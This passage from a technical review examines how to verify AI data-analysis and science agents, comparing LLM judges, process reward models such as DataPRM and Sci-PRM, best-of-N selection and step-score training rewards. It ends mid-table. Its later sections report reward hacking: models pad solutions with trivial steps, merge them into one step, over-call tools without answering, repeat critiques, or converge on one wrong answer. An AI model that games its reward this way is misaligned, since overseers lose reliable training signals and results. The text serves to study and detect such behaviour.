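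Direct evidence on how well models judge conclusions is limited and mixed. *DMAIC-Bench* relied on experts because its three model judges agreed only moderately with them and disagreed with one another. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on AI-generated hypotheses related to their own papers. Three older models rated the same hypotheses, and their scores correlated with the scientists' scores at 0.35 at most. Most of the models' scores fell just above the middle of the scale. The study tested hypotheses rather than finished conclusions, and the scientists' ratings were opinions about what was likely to be true.

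Models did better in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which used published papers on microbes and cancer. They rated the strength of the evidence much as experts did, but missed three of the four presentation errors that a human evaluator had found, including two Venn diagrams with wrong counts. Some models also found errors that the human had missed, and two models invented or distorted others.

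One simple precaution is to give the judge only the question, the method and the numbers at first, and have it write its own conclusion before it reads the agent's. A large difference between the two conclusions would be a reason to investigate.

### Testing other explanations with code

A verifier can also test part of the interpretation by listing other explanations for the result, working out what each would predict, and writing code to check those predictions.

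In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) did this for three hypotheses Kosmos had produced about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. Each was that the activity of certain genes predicted an outcome. Almost any genes might have predicted it about as well, so the researchers repeated each calculation with thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets.

| What Kosmos proposed | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
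|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells respond to damage | Correlation of −0.40 | 76% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation turns down one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 | 34% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation turns up another group of genes | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.4% |
| Twelve genes predict whose prostate cancer returns first | Ranking score of 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing | 1.7% |
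| The same twelve genes, by size of effect | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 37% |

The last row shows why this check is worth doing. The twelve-gene effect had p = 0.007 by the usual test, which most readers would find convincing. But more than a third of random twelve-gene sets gave an effect at least as large, perhaps because many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing.

The audit's own conclusions need the same scrutiny. Nusrat and Nusrat call the DNA-repair hypothesis refuted, but "unsupported" would be more accurate, because the data covered only four cell lines. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of those give a correlation at least as strong as 0.40 in either direction. Even a perfect correlation would arise by chance 8% of the time, so the data could not have passed the usual 5% threshold. They also can't show that the link is absent.

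They also call the CDO1 result well supported, but they tested it on the dataset that Kosmos had used to propose it. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching that dataset, its ranking in the top 0.4% isn't surprising, because about 80 of 20,000 genes would rank that high. A test on new cell lines would show whether the result holds.

Agents seldom do this kind of testing unprompted. Ríos-García and colleagues found that 53% of traces contained hypotheses the agent never tested, and only 7% contained several independent tests of one hypothesis. A verifier can require such tests and check that the agent takes the results into account.

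Code can test only the explanations someone thinks of, and only if the data bear on them. In the blood pressure trial, one explanation for the weak result is that many patients skipped their pills. If the file records how many pills each patient returned, a few lines of code can check whether blood pressure fell more in those who took them, although such patients may differ in other ways. If nobody counted the pills, the agent can only say that the question is open.

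## Training a model to score the steps of an analysis

A process reward model (PRM) learns from thousands of example steps, each with a label such as "correct" or "wrong", whereas a general language model asked to judge an analysis relies on its instructions and what it already knows. A PRM's scores can only reflect what its labels measured, so it is important to know where the labels came from before choosing one.

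### How rollouts produce labels

Lightman and colleagues hired people to label steps in mathematics. Doing the same for data analyses would cost more, because the reviewer has to understand the dataset and the code as well as the argument. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 system, replaced the human labelers with sampling, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) recounts, and many later process reward models use the same method.

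To label a step, a language model continues the trace from that step to a final answer, $K$ separate times. Each continuation is a rollout. If $a_k$ is the answer from rollout $k$ and $a^*$ is the known right answer, the step's share of successful rollouts is

$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{I}(a_k=a^*).$$

The step gets the label "correct" if the share $\hat{y}$ reaches a chosen threshold and "wrong" if it doesn't. Some researchers train on the share itself instead. Nobody reads the step, so the method needs only an answer key and computing time, which makes it attractive where a key exists.

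Suppose $K=8$ and the threshold is 0.5. In one training problem, the agent must determine whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the known answer is yes. The agent runs a t-test on all 400 rows as if they came from 400 patients. The drug has a large effect, so even the wrong test usually leads to the right conclusion. In a second, harder problem, the agent correctly chooses a mixed-effects model, but the language model that continues the analysis usually makes a mistake later.

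| Step | Is the step sound? | Rollouts that reach the right answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on all 400 rows | No | 6 of 8 | Correct |
| Mixed-effects model in a hard problem | Yes | 2 of 8 | Wrong |

Both shares may accurately estimate how often this model will get the right answer from this point. They measure how promising the step is, not whether it is sound.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who trained such models for Alibaba's Qwen team, make this distinction in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They say a PRM should judge the current step, while a value model estimates the chance of future success, and that training on rollout labels produces a value model. Researchers use "PRM" for both, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites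 work suggesting that the two quantities could be "orthogonal", meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. That seems too strong for mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but it is more plausible for a scientific question with only two possible answers.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds with eight rollouts and got the best results by accepting any step from which at least one rollout succeeded. That rule would accept the mixed-effects model. But if the continuing model guessed yes or no at random, at least one of eight guesses would be right 99.6% of the time, so nearly every step would pass. A threshold of 0.5 would still label 64% of these steps correct. If the model guessed at random among four answer options, the at-least-one rule would pass 90% of steps.

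### How good the labels are

The label also depends on which model continues the work. A strong model may repair a mistake, so that the faulty step gets credit for a right answer, and a weak model may go wrong after a correct step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels with human labels on the same mathematics steps, using seven models for the continuations. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67%. Bigger models didn't help. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, slightly less than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

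Xie and colleagues then had a language model read each successful rollout and discard it as evidence if a later step had explicitly corrected the step being scored. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. This filter wouldn't help with the t-test on 400 rows, because those rollouts reach the right answer without correcting the test.

Zhang and colleagues measured how the choice of training labels affects the finished scorer. They trained the same kind of model on rollout labels, on labels from a language model prompted as a judge, and on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. They then tested whether each scorer could find the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there was none, and how well it could pick the best of eight solutions.

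| Source of the labels | Training samples | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three scorers rank in the opposite order on the two jobs, so a team that tested them only by how often they picked a right answer would have preferred the one that was worst at finding errors. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers gave a right answer more often than any of the three scorers, at 66.2%.

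The gap is largest for solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. On average across four benchmarks, a scorer that the team trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the scorer trained on human labels.

To fix this, the team kept a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on a larger set filtered this way reached an F1 of 73.5 and picked right answers 67.6% of the time, finally doing better than choosing the most common answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also concludes that agreement between methods makes automatic labels more reliable. But when a solution uses the wrong test and still reaches the right answer, the two methods disagree if the judge correctly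 flags the test, so the filter discards the example. This keeps a false label out of the training data but also prevents the scorer from learning to detect the error.

A newer approach uses no step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes a verdict on each step and then one on the final answer, and training rewards only the last verdict. The step verdicts should improve to the extent that they help predict whether the answer is right. In the example of the t-test on 400 rows, they again don't help predict this.

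### Picking the best of several attempts

The simplest use of a step scorer is best-of-N selection. An agent attempts a task $N$ times, the scorer scores every step, a rule combines the step scores into one score per attempt, and the highest-scoring attempt is selected. The usual alternative is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no scorer.

The rule for combining step scores should match what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is sound, Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to multiply the scores or take the lowest. If each score estimates future success, the last one already takes the whole attempt into account, and multiplying would count the same doubts repeatedly. Their tests support this, with the last score working best for scorers trained on rollouts and the product or minimum working best for the others. They also found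 that several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of attempts, which means that these PRMs were mostly scoring the answer.

Sampling more attempts makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it can also make it more likely that a flawed one gets the highest score. Suppose that 5% of an agent's attempts contain an error that the scorer misses, and that these attempts look tidy enough to outscore every correct one. The chance that the pool contains at least one of them is 19% with four attempts and 56% with 16.

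Choosing among several attempts with a poor scorer can be less accurate than making a single attempt. When a PRM that Xie and colleagues trained on uncorrected rollout labels chose among eight attempts, the selected answer was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a single attempt by the same agent and 75.8% with majority voting.

### DataPRM

Qiu and colleagues first ran a pilot study of whether general PRMs could supervise data analysis. They had three strong PRMs, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, each choose among an agent's attempts at part of DABStep, a set of multi-step data-analysis questions. The agent was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. At best, using a PRM raised the score from 32.67% with one attempt to 40.00% with 16, which still didn't beat majority voting.

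The general PRMs made two kinds of mistake. First, they passed silent errors. In one trace, the agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around some proposed roads on a map. The code ran and the PRM marked the step correct, but the zone wasn't on the map. The PRMs also gave low scores to exploratory errors. Another agent got a low score for asking for a column called "dataset" that didn't exist, though the resulting error was an ordinary part of a first look at an unfamiliar file.

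DataPRM, the team's answer, is a small model of 4 billion parameters that works much like the agents it checks. For each step it receives the whole trace so far, the step itself, and its own earlier verdicts. It can then write code, run it on the data, read the output and write more code before it decides. Two tools let it put questions about documents and images to other models. It finishes with a short explanation and one of three scores:

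- 1 for a sound step that advances the analysis
- 0.5 for an error that the agent can recover from and that returns useful feedback, such as a wrong file path
- 0 for an error that leads the analysis into a dead end

Qiu and colleagues justify the middle score with a simple formula. Let $G$ be 1 if the step makes progress towards the goal and $I$ be 1 if it reveals something about the data. The score is then

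$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}G+\tfrac{1}{2}I.$$

A wrongly guessed column name has $G=0$ and $I=1$. By the same logic, guessing the same wrong name again should score 0, since the agent learns nothing new.

Both features matter when the scorer chooses between attempts. Suppose two agents analyse the blood-pressure trial in which one clinic writes its patient numbers differently in the two files.

| Attempt | Scorer that only reads the trace | Scorer that checks the data and can give 0.5 |
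|---|---|---|
| A: guesses a column name and gets an error, looks up the names, joins the files correctly, tests, reports | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 0.80) | 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 0.90) |
| B: loads the files, joins them and loses a clinic, tests, reports | 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 1.00) | 1, 0, 1, 1 (average 0.75) |

The first scorer picks the attempt that lost 34 patients. Giving the exploratory error 0.5 wouldn't change that choice by itself, because 0.90 is still less than 1.00. The scorer also has to detect the missing clinic.

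DataPRM's labels come from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rather than from rollouts. The team collected files from scientific data-analysis projects on GitHub and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write most of the questions. Qwen3-235B attempted each question four times and made a first pass over the steps to find typical errors, and people checked the resulting categories. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored the steps with those categories as examples, which produced more than 7,000 training examples. In a manual check of 100 scores, 86% were right. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 78% to 91%.

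This method needs no answer key, so it can cover questions with no known answer. A wrong test also doesn't get a good label just because it gives the right answer. But the scorer can't easily learn to detect errors that the labelling model misses. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on noise in rollout labels, describes this kind of labelling as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one.

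DataPRM's training examples also exclude questions on which every attempt makes the same mistake. Qiu and colleagues kept a question only if the four attempts gave different final answers, in order to concentrate on informative cases. The four VERITAS runs on brain tumours all made the same mistake, so their answers agreed, and DataPRM would have had no chance to learn from such a case.

**Selection.** On the full DABStep benchmark, the published percentages fit a total of 450 questions, so they convert into counts.

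| How the answer was chosen from 16 attempts | Accuracy | Questions right (of 450) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 29.11% | 131 |
| GenPRM-32B | 34.22% | 154 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 36.89% | 166 |
| Majority voting | 38.00% | 171 |
| Qwen3-235B scoring its own attempts | 39.77% | 179 |
| DataPRM | 40.89% | 184 |

DataPRM scored highest with a small fraction of the parameters of its strongest competitors, and it outperformed the model that generated its labels. It answered 13 more questions correctly than majority voting. On 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, which draws on real research code, DataPRM solved 20 and majority voting solved 18. The paper's headline gain on DABStep is 11.28 points, apparently measured against a single attempt. If so, majority voting would provide about three-quarters of that gain without any training.

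The comparison with general PRMs is more impressive. Four of the six, all of which output a score directly, got worse as the number of attempts rose from 8 to 16. The other two, ThinkPRM and GenPRM, write out their reasoning first and improved slightly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the four that got worse, fell from 29.56% with 4 attempts to 24.00% with 16. DataPRM rose from 37.11% to 39.77% to 40.89%.

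A similar pattern appeared in beam search, where the scorer rates unfinished attempts and the agent continues only the most promising ones. As the search grew, results with DataPRM rose steadily from 35.33% to 38.89%, while those with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 33.56% to 30.89%, then rose to 32.44%. An unfairly low score for an exploratory error does more damage in beam search because the agent drops the attempt before it can recover from the error.

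**What running code adds.** Qiu and colleagues also tested versions of the verifier with parts removed. With 16 attempts on DABStep, a version that only read the trace got 175 of 450 questions right. Letting the verifier run code on the data, whether once or repeatedly, raised this to 179, and adding the score of 0.5 raised it to 184. Qiu and colleagues call interaction with the data critical, but a gain of four questions is weak evidence for that. The reading-only version still got 21 more questions right than GenPRM, so if it had the same training examples as DataPRM, those examples probably explain most of DataPRM's lead over the general PRMs.

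One reason may be that selection by final answer gives little credit for catching silent errors that don't change the answer. Running the code would still help an auditor who wants to know whether a particular join dropped a clinic, even if it adds little to a benchmark score.

Filtering doubtful examples out of the training data didn't help much either. With 16 attempts, three filtering methods gave between 39.34% and 40.00%, compared with 40.89% for the full set. Qiu and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than purity, but the differences are again only four to seven questions, and one filtered version did better than the full set with four attempts.

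Querying the data takes time. DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 25 seconds per check, compared with 7,100 tokens and 15 seconds for GenPRM. Running checks in parallel reduced the time to 3.3 seconds but not the number of tokens.

The team then used DataPRM's scores to train a 7-billion-parameter agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. Half of the reward came from the final answer and half from the average step score. The agent reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two sets of questions about tables, and did better than an agent trained on final answers alone.

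With only the outcome reward, the agent's reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps and its attempts became more alike. With step scores, the reward kept rising and the attempts stayed more varied. The share of questions the agent solved at least once in three tries grew only with step scores. The two rewards weren't fully separate, because the team replaced DataPRM's score for the final step with the outcome whenever the two disagreed. All the tests involved calculation and charts. Qiu and colleagues left out tasks that require the agent to train a model, where rerunning a single step can take hours.

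### Sci-PRM

In biology and chemistry, a single tool call can be slow. A search for similar proteins in a remote database often takes minutes, and a training run may need hundreds of thousands of such calls. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore built a scorer that predicts whether a step is valid before anyone runs it.

Their dataset has 17,818 traces from biology, chemistry, physics, earth science and general science, in which an agent reasons, searches the web or runs Python code. When a step uses a tool, the agent may choose an unsuitable one, call it with the wrong inputs, or misuse the output. The step's label combines all three kinds of error into a single verdict, so a low score doesn't show which one is at fault.

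The labels come from two stages.

1. An execution filter runs the step. If the code crashes or takes more than 300 seconds, or a search returns nothing, the step is labelled wrong.
2. For steps that survive, a model samples $K$ rollouts, and the step counts as correct only if the share that reaches the known answer meets a threshold. A language model also reviews the choice, the call and the use of the tool along the way. The paper gives no values for $K$ or the threshold.

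The first stage treats a wrongly guessed column name as a plain error, while DataPRM would give it 0.5. The second stage, like all rollout labeling, can score a bad step well if it leads to a right answer, and lucky answers are common because many of the chemistry questions have four options. The model review may catch some of these steps, but the published rule still depends on the share of successful rollouts.

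Zhao and colleagues then trained Sci-PRM, a model with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce these labels. It reads the question, the reasoning, the proposed code and the output of the previous step, and labels the proposed step "valid" or "invalid". In one example, an agent wrote code to submit a protein sequence to an online service, but the code put the email address in the wrong place and tried to read a plain-text reply as structured data. Sci-PRM correctly rejected the code without contacting the service, while the untrained version accepted it.

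On held-out traces, Sci-PRM's F1 was 0.83 for steps without a tool call and 0.56 for steps with one. The best general models had similar gaps. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that scientific tool use is especially hard to judge, but much of the gap arises because F1 for the label "correct" falls when correct steps are rare. About 78% of the steps without tools are labelled correct, compared with 27% of the steps with tools. Random guessing would score 0.61 on steps without tools and 0.35 on steps with them, a gap of 0.26, which is almost the same as Sci-PRM's 0.27.

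At the same base rates, about 27 of every 100 tool steps have the label "correct". Sci-PRM accepts 18 of those, along with about 20 of the 73 wrong ones. Acceptance therefore raises the chance that a step is correct from 27% to only 48%, so it shouldn't be treated as a pass. Physics code was an exception. There, Sci-PRM accepted 96% of the correct steps, and 76% of the steps it accepted were correct.

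Predicting the verdict is much faster than executing the code. On steps with tool calls in the protein tasks, Sci-PRM took 0.76 seconds and was right 76% of the time. The untrained model, when it could execute the code, took 283 seconds and was right 86% of the time. It spent nearly all of that time waiting for outside services. But about 75% of those steps are labelled invalid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would score almost as well as Sci-PRM. Execution also had an advantage in this test, because failed execution was one of the criteria for labelling the steps.

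Sci-PRM also judges whether a paper returned by a search is real. It detected 88% of fabricated references and accepted 54% of genuine ones, compared with 87% and 18% for GPT-5-Mini. In one case, a search had returned a paper on the Southern Annular Mode, a pattern in the winds around Antarctica, with an identifier that belongs to a paper on water vapour in the atmosphere. Two larger models accepted the reference, while Sci-PRM correctly named from memory the paper that the identifier belongs to. Looking up the identifier in its register would have given a definite answer, and would also work for papers published after the model was trained.

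**Selection and training.** The next table shows the same agent's scores on four benchmarks. In the middle columns, the agent makes several attempts, and either majority voting or Sci-PRM chooses among them. "Perfect choice" means always picking the best attempt available.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Majority voting | Sci-PRM | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSEarth (earth science) | 49.21 | 49.57 | 51.66 | 55.68 |
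| BioProBench (laboratory protocols) | 61.04 | 64.21 | 66.04 | 74.56 |
| Mol-Instructions (proteins and molecules) | 37.53 | 42.14 | 44.22 | 56.68 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 60.13 | 64.65 | 66.17 | 72.79 |

Sci-PRM beat majority voting by 1.5 to 2.1 points on every benchmark. It closed only 14% to 34% of the gap between majority voting and a perfect choice, though Zhao and colleagues write that it closes this gap significantly.

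It may be losing some ground through its combining rule, which adds up the step scores and subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each of the $T$ steps:

$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t-\lambda T.$$

Without a per-step penalty, eight steps scoring 0.8 each would total 6.4 and beat five perfect steps, which total 5. The penalty has to exceed about 0.47 for the five perfect steps to score higher. Since Sci-PRM's labels come partly from rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the last step's score alone might work better than the total.

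As a training reward, Sci-PRM outperformed a model that scored only the final answer on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome reward | Sci-PRM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSEarth | 49.21 | 52.12 | 53.72 |
| BioProBench | 61.04 | 68.74 | 69.63 |
| Mol-Instructions | 37.53 | 40.23 | 54.62 |
| ChemBench | 60.13 | 65.18 | 68.90 |

Three of the four gains over the outcome reward are between 0.9 and 3.7 points, and the fourth is 14.4. Zhao and colleagues attribute the largest gain to the long chains of reasoning in the protein tasks, where a single score at the end gives little guidance. That is reasonable, but the grading may also contribute. A note to the results gives another model's score on this benchmark in Rouge-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. If the agents were graded the same way, some of the improvement could be in phrasing.

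### Which errors each design lets through

DataPRM queries the data, which takes time that Sci-PRM saves by predicting the result. The difference in their training labels matters just as much for the errors they miss.

| Step | DataPRM | Sci-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guesses a wrong column name | Gives 0.5 | Learned to reject it, because the code fails |
| A join silently drops a clinic | Can count the rows and find out | Can only suspect it from the code, or from output that a later step prints |
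| A call to a slow outside service has a wrong setting | Sees the error after the agent has waited for it | May reject the call before it runs |
| A t-test treats 400 readings as independent, and the answer is right anyway | Depends on whether the labelling model recognised such errors | Tends to pass, because most rollouts succeed |
| A sound method in a problem that the agent usually fails | Can still give 1 | Tends to reject it, because most rollouts fail |

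An auditor who has a few seconds to check each step has good reason to prefer the first design, at least for tables that load quickly. Prediction is more useful for screening steps that call slow tools, so that a rejected step can be checked again before anyone spends five minutes on it. The drawback, even there, is that Sci-PRM rejects about a third of the correct tool steps.

Both scorers mark one step at a time, so they are poorly suited to noticing steps the agent left out. *AdaPRA* addresses this by having a supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, review the trace and the agent's files every few turns against a list of criteria, such as whether the agent has compared its first working model with a stronger type. The criteria came from comparing high-ranking and low-ranking attempts at data-science competitions. The supervisor also runs its own checks. In one task, which was to classify voice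 clips, a wrong file path made every clip load as silence. No error message appeared, and the agent submitted "unknown" for all 158,538 clips. The supervisor found that the predicted probabilities were identical for every clip, traced this to the path and told the agent how to fix it.

On 38 competitions, the full system raised an open-weight agent's average leaderboard percentile from 44.5 to 69.0. Supervision accounts for 8.2 points of the gain, and the rest came from letting the agent keep its files between attempts. AdaPRA also did better than DataPRM in the same role. But AdaPRA uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model than the 4-billion-parameter DataPRM, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the criteria from the benefit of the stronger model.

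## Using step scores as a training reward

Using step scores to choose the best of several attempts does not change the agent. Training on them as a reward makes the agent better at whatever earns a high score, so attempts with errors that the scorer misses can become more common. Such errors therefore do more damage in training than in selection, where they matter only when an attempt happens to contain one.

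### How the scores enter training

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training compares the attempts with one another. Qiu and colleagues used it with DataPRM, in groups of four. Each attempt earns the reward

$$r=(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t.$$

Here $r_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, $s_t$ is the score of step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The weight $\beta$ was 0.5. Training then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is the distance of its reward from the group average in standard deviations:

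$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose an agent analyses the blood-pressure trial four times and gets a wrong answer each time. With the outcome reward alone, all four attempts earn 0, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Orchard* that every attempt in such a group still uses compute. Compute is wasted in the same way when all the attempts succeed.

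Now suppose the step scores of the four failed attempts average 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Attempt | Mean step score | Reward with β = 0.5 | Distance from the group average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.15 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −1.1 |

The agent can now learn from its best failed attempt. The advantages are the same for any $\beta$ above zero, because doubling $\beta$ doubles both the differences and the standard deviation. Even with $\beta=0.01$, the step scores alone would determine what the agent learns from this group.

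Such groups are common on hard tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all four attempts have the same outcome with probability $p^4+(1-p)^4$. This probability is 12.5% when the agent succeeds half the time and 66% when it succeeds one time in ten. On hard tasks, the scorer alone would therefore decide most of the comparisons, even though the reward formula appears to give it only half the influence.

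In groups with mixed outcomes, $\beta=0.5$ ensures that a failed attempt never outranks a successful one, because a right answer earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.5. With $\beta=0.7$, a failure with a step average of 0.95 would earn 0.67 and outrank a success with a step average of 0.5, which would earn 0.65.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise. If the four step averages had been 0.609, 0.600, 0.597 and 0.594, the advantages would again be 1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. Differences this small could easily disappear or reverse if the scorer ran again, but they would change the agent as much as the large ones. Some trainers leave out the division, so small differences have small effects and $\beta$ matters again.

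The formula also gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. If attempt A consisted of nine sound steps and a faulty join that dropped a clinic from the data, training would make the join more likely along with the sound steps.

### Averages, sums and minimums

The rule for combining step scores affects what the agent learns, even if every score is correct. The table compares three rules.

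| Attempt | Step scores | Mean | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads the files, then loses a clinic in the join | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, plus three trivial correct steps | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Guesses a wrong column name, looks it up, then works correctly | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Works correctly from the start | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The three trivial steps might list the folder, print the column names and print the first few rows. They raise the mean step score from 0.5 to 0.8, although the clinic is still missing. If the reward is the sum of the step scores instead, the padded faulty attempt gets the highest reward of the four.

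Adding filler steps can't raise the minimum score, but using the minimum as the reward penalizes exploration. One wrong guess halves the reward for an otherwise sound analysis. If the scorer could give only 0 or 1 and gave the guess a 0, that analysis would receive no more reward than the one that lost a clinic. An agent trained this way could learn to avoid any step that might fail, including useful first looks at unfamiliar data.

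*Stop Summation* (2025) recommends using the minimum step score for mathematical reasoning, because summing the scores taught a model to produce more thinking steps instead of solving the problem. When training used the average score per step as the baseline, it penalised responses with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

In data analysis, a step is an action with its output, so an agent can't create extra steps by adding paragraph breaks. But it can still add steps by running trivial commands, or put the whole analysis in one script so that the scorer has only one step to judge.

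Qiu and colleagues let the outcome override DataPRM's score for the last step, so the last step of a failed attempt always scores 0. This rule can also favour longer attempts. If every other step is perfect, a failed attempt averages 0.75 over four steps and 0.9 over ten, so the longer one would score higher in a group where every attempt fails.

### Agents that exploit the scores

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compared several reward formulas while training a small mathematics model. They had built the scorer without an answer key by having a model check each step 16 times and taking the majority verdict. One formula, which closely resembled Qiu and colleagues', put 40% of the weight on the share of correct steps and 60% on the scorer's verdict on the whole solution.

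This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four tested. The model learned to break simple operations into many small steps, and its training reward rose steadily. Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, which led the model to merge whole solutions into one step. Half of the reward in DataPRM's training came from known answers rather than the scorer, which gave it some protection that this experiment lacked.

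The most accurate version applied the advantage only to steps whose verdict agreed with it, so training didn't penalise a correct step in a failed solution or reward a wrong step in a successful one. Accuracy averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for a reward based only on the scorer's overall verdict and 38.0% for one based on the answer key. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem in either moves the average by about a point. Without a penalty for extra steps, this version also produced heavily padded solutions, because the scorer was less reliable on long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong.

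Agents that use tools have shown similar behaviour. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents trained with a fixed weight on the process reward. After 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. A data-analysis agent that behaved the same way would inspect the data thoroughly but often fail to answer the question.

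Reducing the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. The agents then scored 0.568 on average across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, so the process reward added little to the final score. They also reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than agents trained with a fixed process weight.

Fixing one exploit can leave room for another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. The first version of the reward measured how many of the human's points the model covered, so the model wrote far too many points. The next version also penalised surplus points, but after long training the model began repeating the same critique. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scorer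 to check for repetition first.

In both studies, the warning sign was that the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Anyone training an agent on scientific questions without known answers won't see this, so they need a separate set of questions with known answers that is never used to compute the reward.

Rewarding agreement between attempts, instead of checking against an answer key, can fail in the same way. Rahman and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the most common of 16 answers. At first this worked about as well as using the answer key, but after 150 training steps the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

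### Scores that ignore the method

Training can also go wrong when the scorer is accurate but checks too little. Suppose it can confirm only that the code ran and that the reported numbers came from the code's output. Two of four attempts at the blood-pressure trial run a t-test on all 400 rows, and the other two average each patient's readings first. If all four attempts pass both checks at every step, they all get full marks. If their final answers are also all correct or all incorrect, training does not steer the agent toward the correct method.

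The reward can even favour the wrong analysis. Suppose the two correct analyses, which need more code because they average the readings, each run into one harmless error and recover.

| Attempts | Step scores | Mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that test all 400 rows | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | +1 |
| Two that average each patient's readings first | 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

Every score is correct by the scorer's own standard, but training on these scores makes the wrong test more likely. The agent would learn to write tidy, well-sourced reports of p = 0.017 from that test. The gains that DataPRM and Sci-PRM produced as training rewards don't show whether this happens in practice, because the benchmarks graded answers, not the choice of method.

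### A student experiment on rewarding methods

The most direct test of a reward for sound methods is in *SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a student report for a Stanford course. Ma trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter agent to analyse data on gene activity. The first was rewarded only for outcomes. The second was also rewarded for execution, meaning that its code ran, used the data and produced output. The third had all of these rewards plus six checks on its method.

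The six checks covered normalising the data, misusing raw counts, choosing a suitable test, correcting for multiple tests, data leakage and grounding the final claims. They inspected the variables in memory as well as the text of the code. Ma also made them harder to exploit. For example, a table had to exceed a minimum size to count as normalised data, and just writing the word "adjust" didn't count as correcting the p-values. The leakage check was still little more than a placeholder.

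A fourth version of the agent learned from a small trained scorer, built with DataPRM's recipe, instead of from the rules. Ma trained each version three times and tested it on 24 held-out tasks. The last column shows results from a separate benchmark of 41 biomedical analyses, where a language model checked the agent's work against expert-written criteria.

| Reward | Tasks solved before training | After training | At the best point during training | Expert criteria met |
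|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Outcome and execution | 22.2% | 20.8% | 50.0% | 45% |
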